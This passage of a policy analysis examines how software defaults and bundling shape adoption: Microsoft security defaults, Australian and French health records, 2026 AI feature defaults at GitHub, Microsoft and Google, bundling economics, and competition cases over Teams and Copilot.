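Tenants created before October 2019 did not get the package, and many stayed unprotected. In 2022 Microsoft started turning it on for existing customers that had not changed their security settings since they began using the service. Weinert expected this to protect another 60 million accounts, which gives some idea of how much business software runs on settings no administrator has changed.

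The same company gave older and newer customers opposite defaults, and many in both groups kept theirs. The older customers' inaction was probably not a considered preference, since the protection was free and Weinert thought many organisations did not know it existed. Newer customers had more reason to notice their setting, because employees see a login prompt straight away and can complain about it, but most left the setting unchanged.

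When Microsoft changed the setting for existing customers, it told administrators by email and in their message centre, then showed them a prompt when they signed in. Administrators could accept the change, refuse it or postpone it for up to 14 days. But once the package was on, all users in the tenant had to register for MFA within 14 days.

Weinert reported that organisations with security defaults had 80% fewer compromised accounts than Microsoft's customers as a whole. By the earlier estimate, an organisation of 10,000 would then have 10 hacked accounts a month instead of 50. But this was not a controlled comparison, and the two groups differed in age and probably in size. Weinert thought that organisations without IT staff suffered the most break-ins. If they were more likely to rely on security defaults, the comparison would understate the benefit. It could also overstate the benefit,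 because newer customers may have had fewer of the outdated programs that attackers exploit.

The closest AI equivalent is an operating default that a vendor sets for a whole tenant, like Google's automatic meeting notes. But many administrators have doubts about AI notes of confidential meetings, whereas few would argue against safer logins, so more of them may reject an AI default than a login default, if they know about it.

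### Two national health records

Australia and France each built a national electronic health record that people had to ask for, then changed the law so that everyone would get one unless they objected. In both countries, the new default applied to citizens.

Australia's system, now called My Health Record, began in 2012. People had until 31 January 2019 to refuse a record before the government created one for everybody else. France's shared medical record dates from a 2004 law and had two failed launches, according to *Mon espace santé* (2024), a chapter by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court. A third attempt produced about a quarter of the 40 million records the government wanted. In 2022 the government automatically opened accounts in a new service built around the medical record, Mon espace santé ("My health space").

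The Australian record counts below come from the Australian Digital Health Agency's *Statistics and Insights* (2020). The Australian objection rate comes from the national audit office (ANAO), and the figure for patients comes from McDonald's *ADHA touts growth in My Health Records with clinical information* (2020). The French objection rate comes from esante.gouv.fr's *COSUI Ségur numérique #10* (2024), a government progress report, and the other French figures come from the Cour des comptes.

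| | Australia | France |
|---|---|---|
| Records under opt-in | 5.89 million (July 2018) | 10.1 million (end of 2021) |
| Records under opt-out | 22.55 million (July 2019) | 65.1 million (2022) |
| People who objected | 9.9% | 1.4% |
| Early use by patients | 2.07 million records ever opened by a patient (late 2019) | 15% of accounts activated (January 2024) |

Enrolment roughly quadrupled in Australia and rose more than sixfold in France, but use lagged far behind. In Australia, patients had opened fewer than one in ten records, even counting the years when only volunteers had them.

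Some Australians stayed enrolled in My Health Record without knowing they could opt out. The ANAO reports that only 16.5% of Australians knew about the opt-out in June 2018. By February 2019 the figure was 69.2%, so about three in ten still did not know they could have opted out. More time also led more people to opt out. iTnews' *Millions opt-out of My Health Record* reports that roughly half of the 2.5 million opt-outs came after the government extended the deadline by two and a half months.

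#### Australia's doctors and the empty record

Automatic enrolment did solve one problem for doctors. Daniel Byrne, a general practitioner (GP) in Adelaide, told newsGP in *Is My Health Record becoming useful to GPs* that under the opt-in system nobody used the records because they were empty, so they stayed empty. The number of records containing any data rose from 5.39 million in January 2019 to 19.4 million in June 2020. But nearly 90% of the documents in the system by then came from government agencies, which already held data such as insurance claims, rather than from the people treating the patients.

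The law had not changed the default for healthcare organisations, which still had to register. The share that had done so rose only from 22.8% to 24% in the six months after the opt-out period ended. This low figure includes many specialists and care homes, whereas 86% of general practices and 75% of public hospitals were already taking part.

Registration did not lead to much reading of the records either. *Leveraging digital technology in healthcare* (2024), by the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, found that incomplete records and poor usability still held the system back after more than A$2 billion of investment. According to the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), the Commission estimated that healthcare providers viewed only about 2% of the documents other providers uploaded. In a survey by the college, 31% of GPs rarely or never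 used the system (RACGP, 2024).

Use has since grown quickly. Patients viewed their own information about 14 million times in July 2025 and 27 million times in July 2026, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency's *My Health Record* (2026). By then 99% of GPs had used the system at least once, but only 45% of specialists had. The agency's *My Health Record use surges as Agency improves access for clinicians* (2026) puts the increase in clinicians' views since May 2023 at 866% for imaging reports and 642% for pathology reports. It gives no starting numbers, so the growth could be from a very low base.

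In May 2023 the government announced Share by Default, a policy that requires pathology and imaging providers to upload their reports. The requirement took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Pulse+IT's *My Health Record* news page. Providers can leave a report out if the patient asks, and must keep evidence of the reason for two years, as EMPHN's *My Health Record* guidance explains. Despite its name, the policy is a mandate for providers, with an opt-out for patients. Most of the growth in viewing by clinicians came before the requirement took effect, although some providers may have started uploading early.

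#### France's accounts and the doctors' software

France paid for much of the change in doctors' behaviour. A €2 billion digital-health programme helped fund software that could send documents to patients' records, in some cases automatically. Uploads rose from 56 million documents in 2022 to 148 million in 2023 and 428 million in 2025, according to *Mon espace santé* (2026), a presentation by the health authorities on esante.gouv.fr. Doctors also had a legal duty to upload documents, but the Cour des comptes pointed out that there was no penalty for ignoring it.

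Uploading remains uneven. The Délégation au numérique en santé's *Baromètre du partage des données de santé* (2026), a government progress report, found that hospitals sent a discharge letter to the record after 77% of stays in the first quarter of 2026, while doctors outside hospitals uploaded something after only 27% of consultations. It also found that 51% of doctors in private practice uploaded at least one document a month.

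Patients had activated more than 24 million accounts by March 2026, but only about 2.5 million people logged in each month. Each month, nearly 70,000 health professionals consulted the records and viewed about 900,000 documents. At that rate they would view around 11 million a year, far fewer than the 428 million uploaded in 2025. Some of those views would be repeats or of older documents.

France's experience also shows that a default can change without a formal review. A parliamentary amendment introduced automatic enrolment, so the government prepared no impact assessment and did not consult the data protection authority on the principle. The Cour des comptes criticised the lack of any prior assessment of what the service would add.

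For patients, both systems most resemble an access default for AI, because the record already exists but patients must choose to open it. The systems also partly resemble an operating default, since documents can accumulate without the patient doing anything. In France, professionals can add documents even to an account the patient has never activated, and can read them with the patient's consent.

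Neither country's enrolment default changed what a doctor had to do to read a record. French hospital staff had to leave their own software and open a separate website, and in March 2023 only 22 institutions had consulted a record. Doctors' representatives told the Cour des comptes that they found the system complicated and doubted it would improve care. The next round of French software updates is meant to let doctors open a patient's record in the program they already use.

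## How do vendors switch AI features on in workplaces?

AI vendors can add AI to programs that employees already have open all day, an advantage that France's health authorities lacked. In most business software, an administrator can still block a feature for the whole organisation. During 2026, several large vendors changed what happens if the administrator does nothing.

### GitHub's default for new models

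GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs a website where programmers store and review code. Its AI assistant, GitHub Copilot, lets users switch between models from several developers. On Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise, the plans for employers, each new model once stayed off until an administrator turned it on.

In late July 2026, GitHub announced that Copilot Business and Enterprise users would get each new model once it left the preview stage, unless an administrator opted out (*Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise*). The policy was due to take effect on 26 August. Administrators could change the setting during the 28 days before that, but nothing changed for users in that period.

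Up to two settings now determine whether someone can select a model. If an administrator has enabled or disabled that specific model, that setting applies. Otherwise, the model follows the general policy, which is on unless an administrator has turned it off. Changing the general policy changes every model without its own setting at once.

According to GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models*, every new model starts out with no decision from the company on whether to allow it. A company that has decided on every existing model will therefore still get the next one automatically, unless it has also turned off the general policy.

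GitHub made some exceptions. Preview models stay off, as do open-weight models such as DeepSeek, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The default also cannot switch on a model that breaks an employer's restrictions. Some employers, for example, allow only models that process data in a particular region or meet FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stays off because GitHub's data retention agreement does not cover it, so in this case at least, GitHub evidently thought the handling of customers' data was a reason to ask first.

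GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* describes a gradual rollout from 26 August to 1 September, so some administrators may have seen no change on the first day. In the same announcement, GitHub said it was considering requiring administrators to set the general policy themselves, so that each policy reflects "an explicit, intentional choice rather than an inferred one". That could amount to an active choice. The weakness of the current arrangement is that it infers consent from silence.

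Less than a year earlier, GitHub had taken the opposite approach to settings that customers left unconfigured. A large customer's GitHub account, called an enterprise, can contain several "organisations", such as the divisions of a company. In November 2025 GitHub fixed a fault that had let organisations switch on Copilot policies that their enterprise had never configured (GitHub 2025). After the fix, any policy the enterprise had not configured was disabled for its organisations. GitHub said it aimed to keep policies restricted until the enterprise's administrator explicitly enabled or delegated them.

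### GitHub's default for new features

On 24 September 2026, GitHub announced a second policy, which extended default enablement from Copilot's models to its features. Administrators again had 28 days to respond, until 22 October. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) quotes GitHub's documentation: "If you don't take action, unconfigured features will be enabled on October 22."

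Administrators can choose between three settings. "Enabled" makes current and future features available. "Disabled" keeps undecided features off and requires an administrator to approve each new one. "Let organizations decide" leaves the choice to each organisation's owner. As with the models, GitHub preserved explicit choices and left preview features off. If a feature leaves preview, any choice an administrator has already made about it still applies.

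The policy names Copilot code review, in which the AI comments on proposed changes to a program, and access to MCP servers, which connect Copilot to tools and data outside the code through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. It also covers the other features on one of GitHub's settings pages, but Digital Matters found that neither the announcement nor the documentation listed them all. Before the deadline, a banner on the settings page told administrators how many of their settings were still undecided, which helped only those who opened the page.

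GitHub again introduced the policy gradually, according to a notice on its blog. The date a feature came on therefore differed between customers, which would make the effect harder to measure.

The consultancy Convective's *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22* points out that when organisations are left to decide, any feature an organisation's owner hasn't decided on still follows the default. A head office that delegates the decision to get more careful local review may get no review at all in its least attentive divisions.

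A division that never reviews its settings can also affect one that does. According to GitHub's documentation on Copilot policies, when someone receives Copilot through two organisations in the same enterprise, the less restrictive setting usually applies. If a bank's payments division blocks a feature and its marketing division never looks at the setting, a programmer with licences from both will probably have the feature. When the licences come from two separate enterprises, the more restrictive setting almost always applies.

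### The work of keeping a default off

Turning off GitHub's model default takes a single action, but it creates continuing work because GitHub regularly withdraws old models. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* lists ten models that GitHub is retiring between 16 November and 18 December 2026. In most cases GitHub suggests a replacement, which customers get automatically if they left the default on. Customers who turned it off have to enable each replacement by hand, or their programmers will lose a model without gaining another.

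KBY Technologies notes that the customers in this position are likely to be those that reviewed their AI tools for data protection or procurement reasons. They can avoid the problem by checking GitHub's announcements every few weeks, but people tend to put off such chores. Once programmers have complained a few times about missing models, an administrator may decide that the default is less trouble.

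The same list of retirements is also the best argument for GitHub's policy. If models last only months, an employer that approves each one individually will spend a lot of time doing so, and may often be approving a slightly newer version of a model it already allows.

### Claude in Microsoft 365, region by region

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. It includes Anthropic's Claude models alongside OpenAI's. In January 2026 Microsoft switched Claude on by default for most commercial customers, but left it off in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). In the spring it added a separate setting for Claude in the Office apps, so administrators who had already dealt with the first setting had to review another.

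On 5 November 2026, *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026) announced that European organisations would get Claude within Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, its commitment to keep European customers' data in the region. Microsoft will then change its European default by turning the models on from 9 December, according to *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (erik365.blog, 2026). *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same date for the UK.

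According to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026), Claude comes on unless an administrator has disabled the setting. This treats administrators who never thought about Claude the same as those who checked the setting in January, saw that it was off, and left it alone because they wanted it off. Neither group has disabled anything, so administrators in the second group must now act before 9 December to keep Claude off.

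An earlier change to Fabric, Microsoft's data-analysis service, created the same difficulty. Customers buy computing capacity to run Fabric, and in February 2026 Microsoft turned on a setting that lets administrators designate some of that capacity for Copilot. According to Microsoft's *MC1217152 Tenant setting update* (2026), customers who wanted the setting to stay off could opt out by switching it on and then off again. Presumably the software could not otherwise tell a deliberate "off" from one that nobody had touched. An administrator who skimmed the notice and saw that the setting was off could easily have concluded that there was nothing to do.

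### A natural experiment without published data

Microsoft's regional defaults for Claude come close to a natural experiment, in which events outside researchers' control give similar groups different treatment, so that comparing them reveals the treatment's effect. The product is the same everywhere, and companies did not choose their country to get a particular Claude setting. From January, Claude was on by default for customers outside Europe and off by default for most European customers. From 9 December, it will be on by default for both groups.

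Comparing Europe with everywhere else at one moment would be misleading, because European companies may use AI differently for other reasons. It would be better to compare the changes:

effect of the default = (change in Claude use in Europe after 9 December) − (change in Claude use elsewhere over the same weeks)

As an invented example, suppose the share of Copilot users who work with Claude in a given week rose from 4% to 16% in Europe, and from 20% to 23% elsewhere. The estimated effect would be 12 − 3 = 9 percentage points. Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the effect of anything that happened in both regions, such as the release of a better version of Claude.

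But it does not remove the effect of changes that happen only in Europe, and Microsoft is moving data processing into the EU Data Boundary as well as changing the default. A German company that had refused Claude because its data would leave the region might now have switched it on even if the default had stayed off, but its use would still be counted as an effect of the default. Researchers could reduce this problem by looking separately at tenants whose administrators had already enabled Claude. Those tenants get the new data arrangements without a new default, so the default cannot explain any increase in their use. However, they are also the keenest customers and may respond differently from the rest.

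Measuring the effect of these defaults would require figures that Microsoft has not published. The most important are weekly use by region before and after each change, and the number of tenants whose administrators had made an explicit choice. Figures on how often users chose Claude themselves and how often the software selected it would also help. *Microsoft-Daten* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports Microsoft figures in which Claude falls short of Copilot in Word, Excel and Outlook, but a comparison between products cannot show the effect of a default.

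### Google's automatic notes

Google's automatic meeting notes were on by default for Business plans and off by default for Enterprise plans. Because Enterprise plans are aimed at larger organisations, the customers who got the notes without asking were probably smaller on average, and so more likely to keep the default.

This split could also serve as a natural experiment, but a weaker one than Microsoft's, because customers choose their plan. A ten-person charity and a multinational bank differ in too many other ways for comparing their meeting notes to reveal much about defaults. Comparing organisations of similar size on different plans would be more informative.

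Google varies the default by region for the Workspace features that draw on people's email and documents, as Microsoft did with Claude in January. GitHub's exceptions depend mainly on the model. All three companies have excluded some customers or products from the default, so none of them seems to think that a customer's silence is enough reason to switch a feature on in every case.

The 2026 changes also differ in how much happens when nobody acts.

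| Change | If the administrator does nothing | Type of default |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot models, from 26 August | Users can select new models | Access |
| GitHub Copilot features, from 22 October | Users can work with new features | Mostly access |
| Google Meet notes on Business plans, from September | Notes start in meetings of three or more people | Operating |
| Claude in Microsoft 365 Copilot in Europe, from 9 December | Users can work with Claude | Access |

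The access defaults are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. GitHub's *Simplified Copilot model enablement experience for individual users* (2026) explains that individual subscribers can let an automatic mode choose the model. GitHub has since released Copilot Fusion, which distributes tasks among models. If an employer's staff use a tool like this, a newly enabled model could do some of their work without anyone selecting it. This is an access default for the assistant, because the programmer still chose to ask Copilot for help, but it works like an operating default for the model.

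Code review can also move from one type to the other. The October policy makes it available, but a team that sets it to run on every proposed change will get comments without requesting them each time. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that reviews would use a "Balanced" level of effort by default, so even a team that chose automatic reviews may not have chosen how thorough they are.

### Who pays by default

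Vendors also set defaults for whose budget pays for an AI feature, and these matter more when the vendor charges for each use. When an employee with a Copilot licence requests a code review, the cost comes out of the employee's own Copilot allowance by default. In October 2026 GitHub gave organisations the option of charging reviews to a central budget instead (*Copilot code review*, 2026).

The two arrangements probably lead to different behaviour. Programmers who pay for reviews from a limited allowance have a reason to save them for difficult changes. If a central budget pays, they have little reason not to request a review for every change, and the finance department will find out about the extra cost when the bill arrives.

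A default that makes a model available can also be a decision about spending. On 17 November, GitHub introduced two of Microsoft's models, MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash, and switched them on for employers that had kept the default. KBY Technologies reports that GitHub charges for both according to use. These employers owed nothing until someone used the models, but their programmers could start doing so immediately. Microsoft 365 customers will face a similar issue this month, when more features with usage-based billing become visible to them, according to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates*. Employees are unlikely to run up charges on those features before they can see them.

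### Interfaces that make AI hard to refuse

Even when a feature is optional, its design can make refusing it difficult. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) examines how technology companies have redesigned familiar interfaces around AI, in products for both home and work. The two main strategies it identifies are giving AI features space and prominence at the expense of existing non-AI features, and describing AI in ways that make it harder to resist. The paper compares these designs with established categories of deceptive design, meaning interfaces that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. The main concern it raises is the environmental harm from the extra AI use.

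The first strategy can strengthen an access default. In principle, users can ignore a button for drafting text with AI. But if it sits where the button for a blank document used to be, people will press it by habit, and those who want the old function will have to look for it. The study documents such designs but doesn't measure how much they increase use, so it is better evidence of what companies do than of how well it works.

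Administrators can meet similar obstacles, such as Fabric's instruction to turn a setting on in order to keep it off. Power Apps, Microsoft's tool for building simple business programs, has a more serious one. Microsoft says in a support article that the tool's generally available Copilot features are on by default and that only Microsoft Support can turn them off. Customers can switch off features in preview themselves, but they lose that control once a feature becomes generally available.

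Combining settings also makes it harder to refuse one part of a product. GitHub announced in August that a single policy would cover Copilot's website chat, its mobile chat and its cloud agent, which can carry out programming tasks by itself. An employer that is comfortable with a chatbot answering questions may be less comfortable with an agent changing its code.

These obstacles may not be deliberate, though they make it just as hard for an administrator to keep a feature off. Fabric's odd procedure looks more like a limitation of the settings page than a trick, and one policy is easier to understand than three.

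### Vendors' reasons and critics' objections

GitHub's main argument for its defaults is that users get the latest models and features without waiting for an administrator. When it made a similar change for individual subscribers in February, it said the aim was to reduce friction and confusion about which models were available. The argument is reasonable where administrators would otherwise neglect the settings, since a company that already lets its programmers use Copilot probably does not want them limited to an older model for that reason.

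The argument is weaker when a new feature does something the company has never considered. A newer model for the same task resembles an update, whereas a connection to outside tools and data raises new security questions. Convective singles out MCP servers as the setting it would never leave to a default. It recommends that companies without a process for reviewing AI features keep new ones off, after which they can enable them one at a time. Convective sells help with this kind of work, but its advice is sound because a company that waits to enable a feature loses only some convenience, while disabling it late does not bring back data that has already gone to another company.

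In Britain the objections have extended to the country's reliance on US technology. Constantin reports the Claude change alongside a comment on that reliance from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank: "We cannot do it alone." The new default adds little to the reliance, since an organisation that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot already depends on an American company, but it does add a second American supplier without requiring the customer to choose it.

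Defaults can also inflate adoption figures. Digital Matters reports that by October, GitHub's model policy had turned on Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for organisations that had never changed the setting. A count of organisations with either model enabled would include these as well as organisations that tested the model and chose it. Anyone using that count as evidence of demand would need to separate the two groups. GitHub's settings already distinguish between a model that an organisation has enabled and one that follows the default.

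Vendors usually answer such objections by pointing out that they give notice and let customers opt out. GitHub allowed 28 days for each of its policies, Microsoft announced Claude's move into the EU Data Boundary about five weeks before the switch, and Google gave at least seven weeks' notice of automatic meeting notes. That is enough time for an administrator who reads every announcement and can decide alone, but it may be too little for a hospital whose privacy committee meets once a quarter or a school that receives the notice in August.

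### Off switches that came later

Vendors have sometimes released an AI feature first and given administrators control over it afterwards. Copilot's agent mode, in which the AI works through a programming task in several steps inside the programmer's editor, was at first on for everybody. In November 2025 GitHub gave employers a switch for it, which GitHub set to "Enabled" so as not to interrupt people already using agent mode (GitHub, 2025).

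By then, turning agent mode off meant taking away a tool that programmers had built into their work, and administrators who did so would face complaints. Before the release, they could have kept it off without anyone noticing. GitHub's concern about disruption was genuine, but the disruption arose because GitHub had released the feature before the switch to turn it off.

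## What does bundling AI with other software add?

Bundling takes effect when an organisation buys software, before any default setting matters. The vendor sells an AI feature as part of a larger product at one price, so the customer never decides whether to buy the AI. Our town council, for example, pays for a Google plan because it needs email and shared documents. Gemini came with the plan, so nobody at the council had to find money for an AI tool, compare it with a competitor's or explain to the councillors why the town needed one.

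A vendor can combine either way of selling with either default.

| | Off until someone switches it on | On until someone switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a separate purchase | The customer decides to buy it, then decides to switch it on | The customer decides to buy it, and it works at once |
| AI in a bundle | The customer has paid for it, but it stays off until someone acts | The customer has working AI without having decided anything about it |

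When AI is bundled with other software, customers also save no money by refusing it. A council that switches off the AI still pays the same bill, whereas cancelling a separate AI subscription would save its price.

### Why vendors bundle

Suppose a vendor sells an office suite and an AI assistant to two firms, and serving an extra customer costs the vendor nothing. Firm A would pay up to 21 for the suite and 3 for the AI. Firm B would pay up to 16 for the suite and 8 for the AI.

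If the vendor sells the products separately, it earns the most by charging 16 for the suite, which both firms buy, and 8 for the AI, which only firm B buys. (Only firm A would buy the suite at 21, and pricing the AI at 3 would bring in just 6.) But each firm values the two products together at 24, so the vendor can charge 24 for a bundle and sell it to both.

| | Separate prices | Bundle |
|---|---|---|
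| Firm A pays | 16, for the suite only | 24 |
| Firm B pays | 24 | 24 |
| Vendor's revenue | 40 | 48 |
| Value of the products to the firms | 45 | 48 |
| Firms' gain after paying | 5 | 0 |

The bundle creates 3 of extra value, because firm A now has an AI that is worth 3 to it and costs nothing to supply. But firm A pays 8 more than before, so it loses the gain of 5 it used to make on the suite, and the vendor gets all the value.

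Both firms buy the bundle because they disagree about the value of each product but agree about the total. In *Bundling Information Goods*, Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1999) showed that this tends to happen with very large bundles of unrelated products. A customer who cares little about one item will probably care more about another, so the differences largely cancel out. If customers' values for n products are independent, each with standard deviation σ, the average value per product has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With 100 products, the spread is a tenth of what it would be for one, and the vendor can find a single price that nearly everyone will pay. In a working-paper version, Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1996) described the same trade-off as in the example, that large bundles can get software to people whom a separate price would exclude but also transfer much of the buyers' gain to the seller.

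An office suite with AI is a small bundle of related products, so this result applies to it only loosely. If the firm that most values the suite also most values the AI, bundling can bring in less than selling the two separately. If the two firms' values for the AI were swapped, firm A would pay 21 for the suite and 8 for the AI, and firm B would pay 16 and 3. Separate prices would still bring in 40, but the best bundle price would now be 19, which would bring in only 38.

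AI also costs more to supply than a word processor because every answer takes computing power, and Bakos and Brynjolfsson found bundling most attractive when an extra copy costs very little. If supplying the AI costs 5 per firm and the original values still hold, the vendor earns 35 from separate sales and 38 from the bundle. It still prefers to bundle, even though the AI is worth only 3 to firm A. The same is true of any cost between 3 and 8. In practice, a firm that rarely uses the AI costs the vendor little, and a vendor can limit how much use the bundle covers.

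### Competing with a price of zero

Once a firm has the bundle, a rival's AI must compete with one that costs the firm nothing extra. Suppose each firm values the rival's assistant at 2 more than the vendor's, and firm B values them at 10 and 8. If the vendor sold its AI separately for 8, the rival could win firm B at any price below 10. Under the bundle, firm B already has the vendor's AI and would pay at most 2 for the rival's. If serving a customer costs the rival 3, the rival will stay out of the market even though its product is better.

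More generally:

highest price a rival can charge = what the customer saves by leaving out the bundled AI + the extra value of the rival's AI

With separate prices this is 8 + 2 = 10, and with the bundle it is 0 + 2 = 2.

*Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (Nalebuff, 2004) shows why a vendor facing a rival may prefer bundling its products to cutting their prices. A company with market power in two products can bundle them to make entry harder for a rival that has only one, without charging a low price for each. Economists had traditionally explained bundling as a way to charge customers closer to the most they would pay, as in the two-firm example, but Nalebuff found that the gains from this were small compared with the gains from keeping rivals out.

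The prospect of a bundle can also discourage companies from inventing things. Bakos and Brynjolfsson point out in *Bundling and Competition on the Internet* (1998) that a firm with a single product has less reason to create a new market if a bundler can capture most of the profits. The bundler, however, may have more reason to innovate.

Chicago school economists argue that vendors usually bundle because it is efficient. If customers prefer another company's AI, forcing the vendor's own AI on them lowers what they will pay for the package, so a vendor that bundles anyway has probably found a cheaper or better combination. De Cornière and Taylor show that this argument can fail when the customers are businesses that compete with each other and the seller negotiates a secret contract with each. Bundling can then be profitable and anti-competitive even if it doesn't block or drive out any rival.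 Large employers often negotiate their own software prices, so the model may describe banks or supermarkets reasonably well, but it fits a town council less well because a council has no competitors.

### Microsoft Teams and Slack

The main precedent for bundled AI is Teams, Microsoft's program for workplace messaging and video meetings. From the start, Microsoft included Teams in Office 365 and Microsoft 365, its suites for businesses, alongside Word, Excel and Outlook. The competing messaging company Slack complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. The Commission opened a formal investigation in July 2023, and a second in June 2024 after the video-conferencing company alfaview also complained.

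The European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns* reports a preliminary finding that Microsoft was dominant worldwide in online productivity applications for professional use, and had breached EU law by tying Teams to them since at least April 2019. The Commission's preliminary view was that this gave Teams an undue advantage in reaching customers, and that limits on how well competing tools worked with programs such as Outlook increased the advantage. Microsoft had already started selling some suites without Teams, but the Commission thought this was not enough.

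The case ended in a settlement in September 2025, after Slack and alfaview withdrew their complaints. Microsoft agreed to sell European customers its suites without Teams at a lower price and to let customers with long-term licences switch to them. It also agreed to let competing tools work with its programs and to let customers take their Teams messages elsewhere. These two commitments last ten years, and the others seven. Microsoft applied the new prices worldwide from 1 November 2025. The Commission's decision is binding on Microsoft but does not conclude that it broke the law.

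After a public consultation on its first offer, Microsoft increased the price difference between some suites with and without Teams by 50%. That difference matters because it is what a customer saves by going without the bundled product. In the two-firm example, the vendor could offer the suite without AI at 22 and lose nothing, because neither firm would buy it. That offer would satisfy a regulator that only checked whether an unbundled version existed, but the rival still could not charge more than 4.

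Figures for Teams' growth could not measure how much of it came from the bundle. Microsoft (2025) pointed out that its suites had included communication tools since 2007. The pandemic began within a year of the start of the tying alleged by the Commission. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025) that organisations had relied heavily on communication tools since the pandemic began. A count of Teams users would also include customers who never chose the product, as would a count of organisations with a new Copilot model enabled.

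A better test would compare similar employers that bought the suite with and without Teams, and see how many in each group also paid for a competitor. The settlement makes this easier, since new customers now face a real difference in price. Existing customers would be less informative because, after six years of keeping their meetings and files in Teams, many would stay with it even if they had started only because of the bundle.

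### AI bundles from Google and Microsoft

Google used to sell Gemini as an add-on to Workspace, its suite of email, documents and video calls. In January 2025 it included Gemini in Workspace's business plans and raised their prices. Business Standard went from $12 to $14 per user per month. Customers who had also been buying the $20 add-on now paid $14 instead of $32, while those who didn't want Gemini paid $2 more, even if they switched it off.

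Microsoft has kept more of its AI in separate, more expensive plans. *Microsoft 365 E7 Suite Available* (Miller, 2026) reports that the E7 plan went on sale on 1 May 2026 at $99 per user per month, and that E5, the plan below it, has cost $60 since July. The extra $39 buys Microsoft 365 Copilot, a set of identity and access tools called the Entra Suite, and Agent 365, which lets an organisation manage its AI agents from one place. These would cost $54 if bought separately, so the bundle discounts them by 28%.

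For an organisation with 1,000 employees, moving everyone from E5 to E7 would cost $468,000 a year. The discount makes this a good deal only if the organisation would otherwise have bought most of the additions. The Entra Suite has been on sale since July 2024, and Miller's firm has seen little customer interest in it. Every E7 customer will get it anyway, much as firm A ended up with an AI that it would not have bought at a price of 8.

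Customers can still choose whether to buy E7, because E5 remains available. Miller advises most organisations to start with a small group of heavy AI users, but expects Microsoft to eventually press them to license everyone by arguing that agents benefit even employees who never use one directly. Microsoft followed a similar strategy with E5. If that happens, the decision about AI will become part of the much larger decision about whether to keep Microsoft's office software.

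Smaller businesses can buy Business Standard for $14 per user per month or a version with Copilot for $23.50, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it*. Leaving out Copilot therefore saves $9.50, which gives a competing assistant far more room to compete on price than it has against Gemini in Workspace. But Microsoft also supplies a more limited assistant, Copilot Chat, at no extra charge with many of its licences, as an anonymous provider of AI services (2026) complained to the UK's competition regulator. For customers who need only a basic chatbot, a competitor is again up against an assistant that adds nothing to the bill.

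### The UK investigation into business software

That regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software in May 2026. The CMA's request for comments, *Microsoft's business software ecosystem*, lists bundling and default settings as separate practices that might make it harder for customers to switch.

In October the CMA proposed to give Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow the regulator to intervene in how the company bundles products such as Excel, Teams and Copilot. About 20 million people in the UK use the software each month, according to Reuters' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip* (2026). The CMA attributed Microsoft's strength to the barriers customers face when switching. It is still assessing whether customers can choose AI tools freely and whether rivals can compete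 with Copilot. Microsoft disagreed with the proposal and said customers could use all its products, including Copilot, alongside competing services. A final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, sees little reason to intervene. ITIF's *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) argues that Copilot competes with Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and others, and that Google Workspace has long been gaining share from Microsoft 365. Copilot does have many competitors, but Gemini, the only one of those named with its own office suite, is also bundled, and competition between two bundles does little for a company that sells only AI. Such a company can supply models for a bundle, as Anthropic does for Copilot, but Microsoft then decides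 how its customers encounter Claude.

Some of Microsoft's critics think delay is the main danger. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing expects AI to speed up customers' move from software on their own computers to Microsoft's cloud, where they will be locked in. It wants the CMA to impose rules on Microsoft's conduct without waiting.

### Copilot in home subscriptions

The most detailed allegations about bundled AI concern Microsoft 365 plans for home use. In October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to these plans in Australia and raised their annual prices, from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan. Subscribers with automatic renewal moved to the higher price if they did nothing.

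Subscribers could also have kept their old features at the old price, without Copilot, by switching to a "Classic" plan. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) alleges that Microsoft deliberately left this plan out of the two emails and the blog post that announced the change. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, subscribers learned of it only after they had selected "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next page. The regulator took Microsoft to the Federal Court in October 2025 on behalf of about 2.7 million customers, and is seeking penalties and redress. No judgment had been reported by early December 2026.

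If all 2.7 million subscribers had renewed for a year at the higher prices, they would have paid A$108 million to A$135 million extra. The harm is probably smaller, since some wanted Copilot and others found the Classic plan. The ACCC believes many would have chosen Classic if they had known about it. This is plausible but would be hard to establish from renewals alone.

In July 2026 the CMA opened a similar investigation in the UK, where the Personal plan costs £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without (Stanciuc, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, 2026). The CMA has made no finding so far and promises an update by the end of the year (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026).

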